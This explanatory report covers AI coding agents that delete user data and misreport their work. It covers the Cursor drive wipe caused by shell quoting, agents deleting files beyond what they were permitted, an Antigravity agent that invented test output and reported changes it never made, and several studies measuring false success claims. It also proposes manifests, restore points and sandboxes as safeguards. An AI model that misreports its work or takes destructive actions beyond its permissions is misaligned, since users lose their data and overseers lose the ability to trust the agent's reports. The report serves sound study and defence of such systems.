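Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the user was right about the cause and that Cursor knew about the pattern. The reply confirms the general fault, but nothing in the thread shows that anyone at Cursor examined the drive. The number of deletions comes from the user's analysis of the Windows journal.

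### How the target changed

Windows has two common shells, PowerShell and the older cmd.exe, which follow different rules for working out where each part of a command begins and ends. Problems arise when an agent uses one shell to pass a command to the other.

Programmers put quotation marks around a path so that a space in a folder's name doesn't split it in two. If the whole command is also in quotation marks, the inner marks need a sign to show that they don't end the outer quotation. The agents used a backslash for this, as many programming languages do. With an invented path, the command looked like this, and nobody should try it on a real computer:

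`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\work\tmp\""`

The likely sequence is:

1. PowerShell doesn't treat a backslash as a sign to ignore the next quotation mark. It ends the quotation early, after `rmdir /s /q \`, and treats the path as a separate piece of text.
2. cmd.exe receives a deletion command whose first target is a single backslash.
3. In cmd.exe, a single backslash means the top level of the current drive, so the command starts deleting everything it can from there.

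This sequence is reconstructed from the rules of the two shells. The staff replies are less specific, though one staff member wrote in the thread about the add-on folder that certain quoting between PowerShell and cmd.exe can make a path "collapse to the drive root". The error messages in the June and July reports also fit, since their paths start with a backslash and no drive letter, as one would expect if the command had begun at `\`.

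The July user gave a slightly different explanation, blaming a backslash at the end of the folder's path. But the posted path doesn't end in one, because the agent used the last backslash to escape the quotation mark that followed. Neither the June nor the July path contained a space, so the agent could have left out the inner quotation marks.

The Codex case is less certain. The agent used the same pattern of quotation marks, and the command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, far longer than a small folder should need. The user inferred that the command had targeted the current folder instead of the test folder. The post doesn't mention losses in other folders, which might have occurred if the command had started from the top of the drive. A reply signed "Taylor" said that similar reports existed and that OpenAI would escalate the case, but didn't confirm a cause.

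### The missing approval

In the June case, Cursor's stored conversation showed that the user had accepted the deletion of a single file one step before the disastrous deletion. The three shell commands around the disastrous deletion had no approval field. The user had turned on auto-run, which lets the agent run commands without asking, so Cursor most likely never asked for approval.

An approval prompt might not have helped. The agent had described its command as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", and the command contained the correct path. A user who wanted the empty folder gone would probably have approved it, though the prompt could have helped someone who wondered why an empty folder needed a forced deletion. In the thread about the add-on folder, one commenter pointed out that reviewing the command works only if the user interprets it exactly as cmd.exe does, "which nobody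 does mid-task". The staff member agreed, but still recommended manual approval as the best barrier available.

Cursor also kept a table of files its agents had deleted, but the June deletion wasn't in it. The table recorded only deletions made with Cursor's own file tool inside code repositories (folders under version control), so it didn't include deletions made through the shell. The apparent staff reply confirmed this gap.

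The agent in the June case did recognise what had happened. After the command, it wrote in its stored reasoning that a quoting problem had deleted the top level of drive C and that the move had succeeded. The user found this text only later, while analysing a backup of Cursor's files with another model. The post doesn't include the agent's visible reply. But the user noticed the damage about an hour after the command and at first only suspected the agent, which suggests that they hadn't received a clear warning.

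### Counting deletions while they happen

A planned entry could have prevented these losses, but only if the system supplied its target. An entry copied from the command would have listed one temporary folder. The Codex user suggests working out the full path before deleting and rejecting dangerous targets such as the root of a drive. A dangerous deletion could still pass that check if the check used the path as the agent wrote it and the shells then changed the target.

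Before deleting anything, the agent or a checking program could send a harmless listing command through the same two shells, with the same quotation marks, and stop if it listed the whole drive. Repeating a path through the same tool could have hidden the fault in Gupta's case, but it would help here because the list would contain files that plainly didn't belong in the temporary folder.

A recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything beneath it, also leaves time to stop it after it starts. At PocketOS, by contrast, one request removed the whole volume. In the July case, Windows deleted files one after another for about 40 seconds, averaging roughly 5,150 a second. If the rate was steady, a program that stopped the command after one second would have limited the loss to about 2.5% of those files, and a person who took ten seconds would still have saved about three quarters of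 them.

The planned entry would give the counter a limit. If the temporary folder contained 30 files, the 31st deletion would be a reason to stop, before anyone understood what had gone wrong with the quotation marks. The agent probably couldn't respond in time, because an agent normally receives a command's output only when the command ends. A separate program would have to monitor the count and interrupt the command.

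Windows was already recording the deletions in its change journal while the command was running. But the journal doesn't identify which program deleted a file, and other software deletes files all the time. A counter would raise some false alarms unless it was limited to unexpected deletions outside the planned folder.

Cursor's log contained another warning. About 12 seconds into the July deletion, Cursor recorded that a folder it was watching had disappeared. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, nearly 150,000 items were still to be deleted. The June log has similar messages 13 and 22 minutes after the command. If the deletion was still running then, even a user who had stepped away might have returned in time to stop it. However, the June report doesn't give the time the deletion finished, and the messages could have arrived late.

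Stopping the command would not have restored the files it had already deleted. The July user's drive was an SSD, which can clear deleted data in the background, and many of the files that recovery software found contained only zeros. The order of deletion also matters, because the first 5,000 files deleted might include the only ones the user cared about.

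## Changes that agents reported but never made, and how common misreports are

Agents sometimes report work they never did. On 15 May 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, filed a bug report because the agent had described a feature in detail but almost none of it was on the disk.

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a bug report, describes a session of more than three hours with an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. Near the end, the editor's diff viewer, which shows proposed edits line by line, listed changes to seven files, including two new ones (a 120-line test and a 43-line script). The user clicked "Accept all". The agent then wrote that it had "successfully implemented and verified" the feature, and it produced a document with the output of three passing tests.

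### How the user found out

Before confronting the agent, the user searched the disk and the project's history in Git.

| Check | Result | Possibility it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the whole disk for the two new file names | No match | The files are in the wrong folder |
| Search `index.ts` for the rate limiter (code that caps the number of requests) | Not there | The agent really edited this existing file |
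| `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes | Neither new file | The files exist but nobody has committed them |
| `git log` and `git reflog`, which list commits and resets | Nothing that matches the work | Somebody committed the work and then undid it |
| Search every commit on every branch for the two names | No match | The files are on another branch |
| List project files changed in the last 60 minutes | Only background logs | The agent made other recent edits |

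The whole-disk search is the strongest check on the new files because it doesn't depend on Git or on knowing the right folder. The main project's Git status is weaker evidence because five of the seven files belonged to a repository nested inside it, and the outer status showed only that something in the nested repository had changed. The user also ran `git status` inside the nested repository.

These checks show that the two new files were absent when the user looked. The user concluded that the editor had never written them. That is likely, but the checks would not detect a file that some program wrote and then deleted without a commit.

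The statement that none of the seven changes existed is also slightly too strong. Later in the bug report, the agent notes that the user had confirmed an uncommitted edit to `types.ts`, one of the seven files, though that edit may have come from earlier in the session. A manifest of the task would therefore have listed one change or none, while the agent reported seven. A program could have compared the two lists as soon as the agent wrote its summary, without understanding any of the code. The missing test file would also have shown that the reported test results were false.

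The manifest would have revealed the misreport only if it described the disk after the user clicked "Accept all". A list drawn from the diff viewer would have contained all seven changes, as the agent's account did. The user asks Google for something similar to a manifest, with "Accept all" returning a list of which operations succeeded and which failed.

When the user presented the evidence, the agent said that its edits had been waiting in a "shadow filesystem" and that it had made up the test output. The shadow filesystem could explain why a test run before the user approved the edits had nothing to test, but not why the files were still missing after approval. The agent also said it couldn't tell why its commands had seemed to succeed. Its account, like the Replit agent's confession, would need other evidence to confirm it.

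The search for files changed in the last 60 minutes suggests that this user noticed the problem quickly, so a manifest would have saved them little more than some time investigating. It would have mattered more to someone who believed the summary and relied on a rate limiter that didn't exist. According to the bug report, a gap in security code may go unnoticed for weeks.

Users of Google AI Studio, a website where people build apps with Gemini, have made similar complaints but recorded no checks. In the forum thread *When I build an app, gemini constantly lies to me*, one user writes that the agent claims to have updated files but updates them only after the user objects. Another post describes an agent that claims to delete files when it can only empty them. A manifest would list the file as altered, with a size of zero, not as deleted.

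### A secret that stayed in the mailbox

An agent can also delete something real without removing what it was asked to delete. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents built on OpenClaw fail. The agents had their own email accounts and other tools. One researcher entrusted an agent called Ash with a made-up password, then asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she insisted, it offered to reset the whole email account and asked her to confirm before going ahead.

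Ash then announced "Email account RESET completed" and claimed that the secret was gone, but it had deleted only the email set-up on its own machine. Its owner opened the mailbox on the website of Proton, the email provider, and saw the message still there. Ash had lost its access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the email set-up by hand.

A manifest limited to Ash's machine would have made this worse, because it would have listed a real deletion that seemed to confirm the claim. A useful manifest would have shown that the message was on Proton's servers both before and after the reset. If that entry had been written as a plan before the reset, it would have shown that the reset would cut off the agent's email and leave the secret in place. The right person would also have needed to see it. The researcher who approved the reset was testing the agent and might have approved it anyway,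 while the owner, who would surely have objected, wasn't asked.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and didn't try to estimate how often they do. Other researchers have counted misreports in tests and in real work.

### Misreports in tests

Advani counted false successes in two benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. He collected 9,876 runs by eight model families from a public leaderboard. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, meaning the final state of the simulated system didn't match what the task required. He sorted these failures by the agent's closing message, using word patterns such as "successfully" for claims of success and "I cannot" for admissions of failure.

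By this method, 616 failures (36%) were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were ambiguous. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 drawn from the first two groups.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the system, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because he had only one such setting, with 15 false successes in it.

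The second benchmark, AppWorld, asks agents to do chores in simulated personal apps for things like payments, music and notes. At the end, an agent can write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%).

That figure means that when an agent failed and declared a result, it declared success about three times out of four. It is not the share of all tasks that agents misreported. It covers only two of the benchmark's four agent designs. Advani left out the other two because they write "success" whenever they finish, whatever happened. He also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without declaring a result. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old by the standards of 2026.

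Advani also reports that the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% to 89% across models, combining the two benchmarks. On tau2-bench, the share ran from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, it ran from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. No model appears in both, so the full range mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. On AppWorld, the share was higher at the lowest difficulty level (88%) than at the highest (70%).

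*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested newer models on their claims about what they had read. The study gave twelve models five tasks that each required reviewing every file in a collection, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, leaving 1,140 runs.

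The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). They then had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare each agent's final report with the list of files it had actually opened:

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of the 774 |
| --- | --- | --- |
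| Claimed that the review was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two rows together give the study's headline figure of 80.4% of incomplete reviews being misleading. The split between the two rows varies by model. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest share of any model, but did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 was never silent about the gap, but made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

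Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial.

These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks. Simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rate of incomplete reviews is probably lower than 67.9% when a developer asks an agent to read three short files. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

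In a separate experiment, requiring six of the models to share the work with subagents made complete reviews more common. But the models still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

Developers also track false claims of completion. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores them in its system cards (documents about a model's tests and risks) for Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding. OpenAI had also reported reducing false claims by an earlier model, o3, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have completed the review in 48.4% of the runs where they hadn't. This result is discouraging, but it doesn't directly test that training, because these tasks were long and tedious but possible.

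### Misreports in real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Of these, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a claim that an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed it hadn't.

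This is a share of complaints, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or one for every five or six sessions on average, though one session can contain several. An episode can also have more than one label. In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

The method misses every false report that the developer didn't notice, or fixed without complaining, so these sessions probably contain more misreports than complaints about them.

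Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reports make up a growing share of episodes, even though episodes of all kinds have become rarer per message. When they analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The changing mix of tools may account for part of the trend, because command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months and have a higher share of inaccurate self-reports (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editors).

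In 90.50% of episodes of all kinds, the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But in all of these cases, a developer was paying attention and objected. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of almost half of the inaccurate self-reports from the conversation. They suggest adding snapshots of the project's state to the logs, which would supply much of the information needed for a manifest.

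Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reports and kept those in which the agent had conceded that the user was right. These gave them 339 claims that they could compare with the record of the work. In 235 of these claims (69.3%), the agent had overstated the success of its task.

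All 339 claims were already known to be false or unsupported, so the 69.3% describes the kind of error agents make when they misreport, not how often they misreport. Requiring an admission probably also skews the sample toward errors that are easy to demonstrate.

To measure how common misreports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of 435 reports on actual work, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. The 37.24% is the closest figure here to the rate at which ordinary reports mislead, because the sample didn't depend on anyone complaining.

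The misreport rate needs careful reading because the definition includes claims that go beyond the evidence but might turn out to be true, as well as mistaken explanations of why a program failed. Each report contains about six checkable claims on average, so a report with one bad claim may be mostly accurate. The sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and their habits may differ from those of a company's staff.

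Misreports are usually a nuisance for these developers. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed up, sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer.

### What a manifest could catch

False claims like the Antigravity agent's are the easiest to catch with a manifest, because the files weren't there. The airline refund that Advani describes is just as easy to catch, because the customer's record hadn't changed. For the AppWorld agents that only read data before declaring success, an empty manifest would reveal the error if the task required a payment. It wouldn't help if the task required only an answer about a playlist, since the manifest should be empty whether or not the answer is right.

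Errors in real coding work are often harder to catch. The table groups the 11 subtypes that Yang and colleagues found among the 339 claims. Their counts add up to more than 339 because a few claims have two labels. The last column is a rough judgement based on their examples.

| What the agent got wrong | Labels | Would a manifest expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A number, an action, or which object or version contains the work | 49 | Usually |
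| Whether the work was complete | 110 | Sometimes, if somebody has listed what the task required |
| Whether the result works, or works under a promised condition | 127 | Rarely |
| The outcome of a check, the source of some information, a cause or a technical rule | 66 | No |

One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. It had created only four new files, so the total was ten, and counting the files in the folder before and after would have revealed the error. Another agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or a set of changes proposed for merging into a project), but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A manifest would have exposed this mistake only if it recorded times, not just that the upload succeeded.

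Completeness is harder to check because a manifest lists only what changed. An agent that had to add dropdown menus to a web page changed one form but not the page's separate controls, then reported that all changes were in place. A manifest would have listed the form correctly, and only someone who knew the other controls also needed changing would have noticed they were missing.

The Antigravity user had a similar problem a few days earlier. The agent reported writing six items, and all six existed, but three were empty outlines. A count of new files would have supported the agent's claim, so the manifest would have needed to record sizes or contents to reveal the problem.

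Every entry in the manifest can be correct even when the agent is wrong about whether the code works. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The manifest would have shown both values, but the user's search page requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. Somebody has to run the finished program under real conditions to find such errors.

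Whether a reported change counts as made can depend on which state the manifest covers. One agent added code to create missing database tables and said this ensured the tables would exist. The code discarded all of its instructions because each block began with a comment. A manifest of the source files would have shown the edit, but a manifest of the database after a restart would have shown no new tables.

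A change manifest doesn't record which files an agent read, because reading a file doesn't change it. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, an agent that skipped half the files could produce the same manifest as one that opened them all, with one line for the saved report. Detecting the skipped files would require a record of which files the agent opened, and that record still wouldn't show whether the agent had understood their contents.

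### Asking another model to check

Many developers use a second model to judge whether an agent has done its job. Advani found that this method is poor at detecting false successes. Of the five models he tested on tau2-bench, the best scored 0.64 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished, but false successes contain that language too.

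A simple program trained on the words in the runs scored 0.83. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the program's alarms were false, so someone would still have to check the system itself.

Yang and colleagues got much better results from a detector built on GPT-6 Astra. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and about 91% of its alarms were correct. When given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%.

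The two results conflict less than they appear to. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the judges that Advani tested, and the detector checked each claim against the records of the work instead of giving one verdict on the whole task. The studies also used different standards of truth: Advani compared the judges' verdicts with the final state of the system, while Yang and colleagues compared their detector's results with human labels based on the same session records that the detector could read. If a tool had returned a false receipt, both the human labelers and the detector might have missed the error. A manifest drawn from the system could reveal it, but would not contain the unsupported explanations that the detector could catch.

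### Why the rates don't combine

It's tempting to average these studies and announce that agents misreport some fixed share of their work. The denominators rule that out.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Claims of success | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | "Success" in the status field | 1,879 failed runs with a declared result | 75.8% |
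| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit claims of a complete review | 774 incomplete reviews | 52.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports | 16,118 episodes that drew an objection | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues, admitted cases | Overstated success | 339 false or unsupported claims | 69.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, random sample | Reports with at least one such claim | 435 reports | 37.24% |

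The 616 false successes in tau2-bench are 36% of the failures but 6% of all 9,876 runs. The 36% figure is useful to someone who knows that a task failed and wonders whether the agent would have admitted it, and the 6% figure to someone who has just received a claim and doesn't know whether the task failed.

An agent that falsely claims success in a larger share of its failures can still mislead its user less often. Suppose one agent fails 50 of 100 tasks and falsely claims success in 20 of those failures, a rate of 40%. A better agent fails only 10 of the 100 tasks and falsely claims success in 8 of those failures. Its rate is 80%, twice as high, but it misleads its user on 8 tasks instead of 20.

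Researchers also choose their cases for different purposes. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, labelled 940 of 3,210 runs as unfaithful, or 29%. To build a dataset for training a detector, they made many of the tasks impossible, urged the agent in some versions of the prompt not to give up, and added more examples of whichever label was scarce. The 29% largely results from those choices, and would have been different with other choices even for the same models.

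Pooling the counts wouldn't solve the problem, because some of the studies overlap. The 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified come from episodes that Tang and colleagues had already counted, so adding the two would count the same messages twice.

Press reports don't show how common misreports are, because nobody outside Replit or Google knows how many sessions their agents completed in July 2025 without losing anything. Reporters choose cases that are damaging or dramatic, and Replit's false test reports would probably never have made the news if the agent hadn't also deleted a database. These cases show what can go wrong and how, but ten more of them could mean that agents had become less reliable, that more people were using them, or that editors had become more interested in such stories.

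A usable estimate of how often agents misreport would need a random sample of ordinary tasks, a single definition of a misreport, and a record of the system's state before and after each task. Yang and colleagues had a random sample of sessions and a definition, but they had to judge the reports from transcripts because they couldn't restore the systems the agents had changed.

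## Choosing what to record, when to record it and who checks it

How soon a person should check an agent's change depends on what happens if the change is wrong. If a person had to approve every change, the agent would save hardly any work, but a check only at the end of the task would come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take nine seconds.

### Before, during or after

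The first question is whether anyone can undo the change. Vanlightly asks agent builders this question and gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, which nobody can take back once that person has read it.

How long a change can be undone also matters. Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, describes what happened when the investor Nick Davidov let Anthropic's Claude Cowork organise his wife's desktop. He had allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, bypassing the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered the photos because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, but he would have lost them if he had noticed two months later.

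It also matters whether the agent's next step relies on the change. An empty folder is easy to remove, but the Gemini CLI agent moved a whole project without first checking that its new folder was where it expected.

| Change | When the loss becomes final | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting or overwriting something with no restore point | At once | Entry before execution, with a person's approval |
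| Sending an email or a payment | When the recipient reads it or takes the money | Entry before execution, with a person's approval |
| Deleting or overwriting something that a tested restore point covers | When the restore point expires | Entry before execution, then a count afterwards |
| Creating a folder, record or setting that later steps use | When a later step acts on the mistake | Read-after-write check |
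| Editing files whose earlier versions are safely in Git | Seldom | Comparison at the end of the task |
| Adding files that nobody uses yet | Nothing is lost | Comparison at the end of the task |

The effect of a command matters more than its name, since a move can also overwrite files.

An entry written before execution also needs the full path of each target and a count of the files in it, because the command alone may look harmless. Docker recounts a case from December 2025 in which Claude Code, asked to clean up an old code repository, ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets were project folders, but `~/` was the user's home directory, which held all their documents, photos and passwords. An approval prompt showing the full paths and file counts would have been much harder to approve by mistake than one showing only the command.

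Sometimes the easiest solution is to make the change easier to undo. For example, the agent can move unwanted files to a holding folder and leave the permanent deletion until the following week, after somebody has checked them. Nobody then has to check the files before the agent moves them.

### Barriers prevent more than lists do

Docker argues that the agent should never have been able to reach the home directory it deleted. Inside Docker's sandbox, the agent can access only the folders the user shares, and the user can make some of them read-only so that deletions there fail even if the agent is mistaken. The same command would still delete the writable project folder, including any work not saved elsewhere, but it would leave the rest of the Mac intact.

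A serious objection to manifests is that a list of changes may only report losses, whereas separate environments, narrow permissions and backups prevent them. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, a barrier between the agent and the live data would have done more good than any list. Someone with time for only one precaution should set up that barrier.

But a barrier doesn't correct a false report. The Antigravity agent that reported seven changed files could have made the same report from inside a sandbox. A backup doesn't help someone who believes an agent's claim that none exists, as Jason Lemkin very nearly did. Some agents also have to work on the live system, because a refund issued in a test copy doesn't reach the customer.

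Docker's procedure for risky cleanups includes something close to a manifest. The agent works on a separate branch, and the user reads the output of `git diff main` before merging. Git generates this list of differences, so it doesn't depend on the agent's memory, but it doesn't cover changes to databases or online services.

### Filling in the restore point

The restore-point field should identify a particular saved state and give the time it was saved, what it covers and when it expires. Recording only that backups are on isn't enough. The platform has to supply these details, since the agent usually can't see them.

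Neon, a database company, demonstrates one way to do this with an agent that builds apps. After each prompt changes the app, the platform takes a snapshot of the production database and stores the snapshot's ID in a second database, along with a timeline. The platform can then look up the ID and let the user preview the old version or restore it fully. Because the IDs are in a separate database, an agent that wrecks the app's own database doesn't destroy them. The demonstration takes its snapshots after changes, so the platform would also need to take one before the first task starts.

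An entry can easily mislead users about what a rollback will restore. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that include connected databases, but Replit restores the database only if the user selects it. Although an entry reading "latest checkpoint" would correctly describe what Replit saved, a user who accepted the default settings would get old code with the damaged data. The entry should add "select Database when rolling back".

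A checkpoint feature can also be switched on and save nothing. Tabnine, which makes another coding agent, warns that its checkpoints fail silently on a computer without Git. The list of saved states is better evidence than the settings page, and a trial restore is better still:

1. Restore the saved state to a separate copy, never over the live data.
2. Find an object that the task will change, read its contents, and compare the total number of files or rows with the live system.
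3. Write down how long the restore took.

The copy is necessary because a restore is a large change. Restoring one of Replit's scheduled backups replaces the current data with the old data, and Replit says that getting the current data back requires help from its support staff. Replit also says that a point-in-time restore, which returns a production database to a chosen moment, doesn't change the app. The code may then expect a column that the restored database doesn't have.

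The time a restore takes matters if something else is about to use the data. For example, a four-hour restore won't finish before a payment run that starts in two hours.

Doing this once for each kind of restore point, and repeating it after a major update or a change of subscription, is probably enough. Doing it before every small task would be excessive.

### What four current tools can restore

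The worst losses in these incidents came from shell commands and requests to online services. Undo features in coding agents mostly cover edits that the agent makes with its own file-editing tools.

| Tool | Shell commands | Databases | Files outside the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Probably, for project files, because a checkpoint covers the whole project | Development database if the user selects it; production through a separate restore | No sign that checkpoints include them |
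| Gemini CLI | Not listed as a trigger for a checkpoint | Not listed | No |
| Claude Code | No, with a narrow exception | No | Not stated; coverage depends on the editing tool used |
| Cursor | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently not, since checkpoints cover the codebase |

Replit is the only one of the four with a documented way to restore a database. Users on every plan can roll back the development database. For production, Replit keeps 7 days of history on its Core plan and 28 days on Pro and Teams. Replit still applies structural changes to production when the user publishes, so a Core user who publishes the deletion of a column has about 7 days to notice.

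Google's *Checkpointing* describes a snapshot of all project files, which Gemini CLI takes only when the user approves a file-editing tool such as `write_file`. A snapshot from before an edit could therefore help if a later shell command damaged the project, but a session that used only shell commands might have no snapshot. Anuraag Gupta's agent moved his files with shell commands, so turning checkpointing on might not have given him a restore point. The feature is off by default, and Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, from a small review site, still found it optional in October 2026. Google's *Rewind* describes a separate command that reverses only edits made by the agent's editing tools.

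Gemini CLI stopped working with personal Google accounts on 18 June 2026, though business licences and API keys still work, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. In *An important update*, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) direct people with personal accounts to Antigravity CLI and warn that it won't match every feature at first. They don't list checkpoints among the features they promise to keep, so anyone who has switched should check that Antigravity CLI has them before relying on them.

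Claude Code's limits are the most clearly documented. Anthropic says that a rewind can't undo file changes made by Bash commands and usually doesn't restore edits made by subagents. In the version for developers who build their own agents, however, Anthropic says a rewind can reverse a Bash command's change to a file if an editing tool had already modified that file in the main conversation. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last one.

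Claude Code also skips linked files, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere. After a rewind, it shows how many it skipped, but their names appear only in a debug log that the user has to turn on beforehand. A user who sees "skipped 3 files" may not be able to tell which three.

The clearest description of Cursor's checkpoints is from July 2025, when Cursor described them as local snapshots of the agent's changes to the codebase, separate from Git and cleaned up automatically. Cursor did not mention shell commands or databases. The deletion of drive C in June 2026 suggests caution about assuming that checkpoints cover shell changes, because Cursor's table of deleted files omitted a deletion made through the shell.

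The feature also varies between versions of Cursor. A reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option* explains that cloud and background agents have no restore button, by design. A user in *Rewind doesn't work when opening old chats in CLI* reports losing the rewind history after leaving a chat and returning to it. Another, in *Cursor restore doesn't work*, found that a restore in a long chat reversed only some of the changes, and a reply promised a more stable version soon. These are single reports, but a trial restore would have revealed each problem before the user needed the feature.

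Checkpoints can also cover shell commands. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, takes a checkpoint before file edits and before commands such as `rm` and `mv`. It takes at most one per directory in each turn, so a file that the agent creates and then deletes in the same turn may not be in any checkpoint. A check based on a list of command names might also miss a deletion inside a script.

GitHub's Copilot CLI reports how many files a rollback restored and notes any it skipped, which is more than most tools do. But it doesn't capture file changes for a turn that alters more than 500 files, which is the kind of turn a user is likely to want to reverse. According to one passage on GitHub's page, a rollback leaves the user's later edits in place, but according to a warning on the same page, it reverts them. A user with unsaved work would be safer testing a rollback in a scratch folder first.

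### Why the agent shouldn't fill in the table

Planned entries need to state what the agent intends to do, and the agent is the best source for that. But if it wrongly believes it has archived 40 invoices, it will write 40 in both its account and its table, so the two will match even though both are wrong.

Some changes during a session don't go through the agent. *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* describes a user's uncommitted work disappearing during an agent session. Someone replied on Cursor's forum that the editor had apparently run Git commands internally without asking, and that the user could probably recover the work with `git stash pop`. The agent couldn't have listed this change from memory, but comparing the project's files before and after would have shown it.

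A wrong belief also damages later work, and hiding the original error can make this worse. In one test, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent at 319 points where it had entered a wrong value in a grid. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from different versions of the history, and measured the share of the next few targets that ended up correct.

| What the history contained | Targets correct |
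| --- | --- |
| The original error, unedited | 50% |
| The correct value, presented as something the agent had already entered | 44% |
| The original error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original error and a truthful note giving the correct value | 66% |

In the second row, the history looked clean but the grid still held the wrong value, and the models did worse than with no edit. Something similar could happen when software shortens a long conversation and "tried to save the file" becomes "saved the file". But the researchers didn't test such summaries, and their note differed from the edited history in other ways besides being true, such as coming as a message from the user.

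About three quarters of the note's benefit came from the correct value it named, and in a follow-up test that value alone kept most of the gain. A warning that named the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect. So when a manifest exposes an error, sending the agent the actual and expected values is better than writing "this step failed, please check".

False reports of failure also cause problems. In the simulated apps, some tasks involved adding a row to a database. When the row had been added but the history showed that the write had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of its attempts, compared with 4% when the history correctly showed success. If the row were a payment, someone would have paid twice. Checking the database for the row before any retry would prevent most of these duplicates.

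Undo features can produce the same mismatch. If a user reverts the files but keeps the conversation, the agent's history still contains success messages for edits that no longer exist. Google notes that the user may need to tell the model that the files have changed. Gemini CLI's `/restore` command avoids the problem by returning the files and the conversation to the same point.

### Who repairs the damage

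Vanlightly concludes from the Replit and Gemini CLI incidents that repairing the damage after an agent goes wrong (remediation) needs its own plan. His main argument is that the agent will base its repairs on the same mistaken picture that led it to do the damage. After reading Gupta's session, he wasn't sure he would want such an agent even to attempt repairs.

Vanlightly accepted Gupta's first account of the loss, but Gupta later found the files, which if anything strengthens the argument. An agent that started rebuilding the project would have been repairing a loss that hadn't happened, and might have overwritten something.

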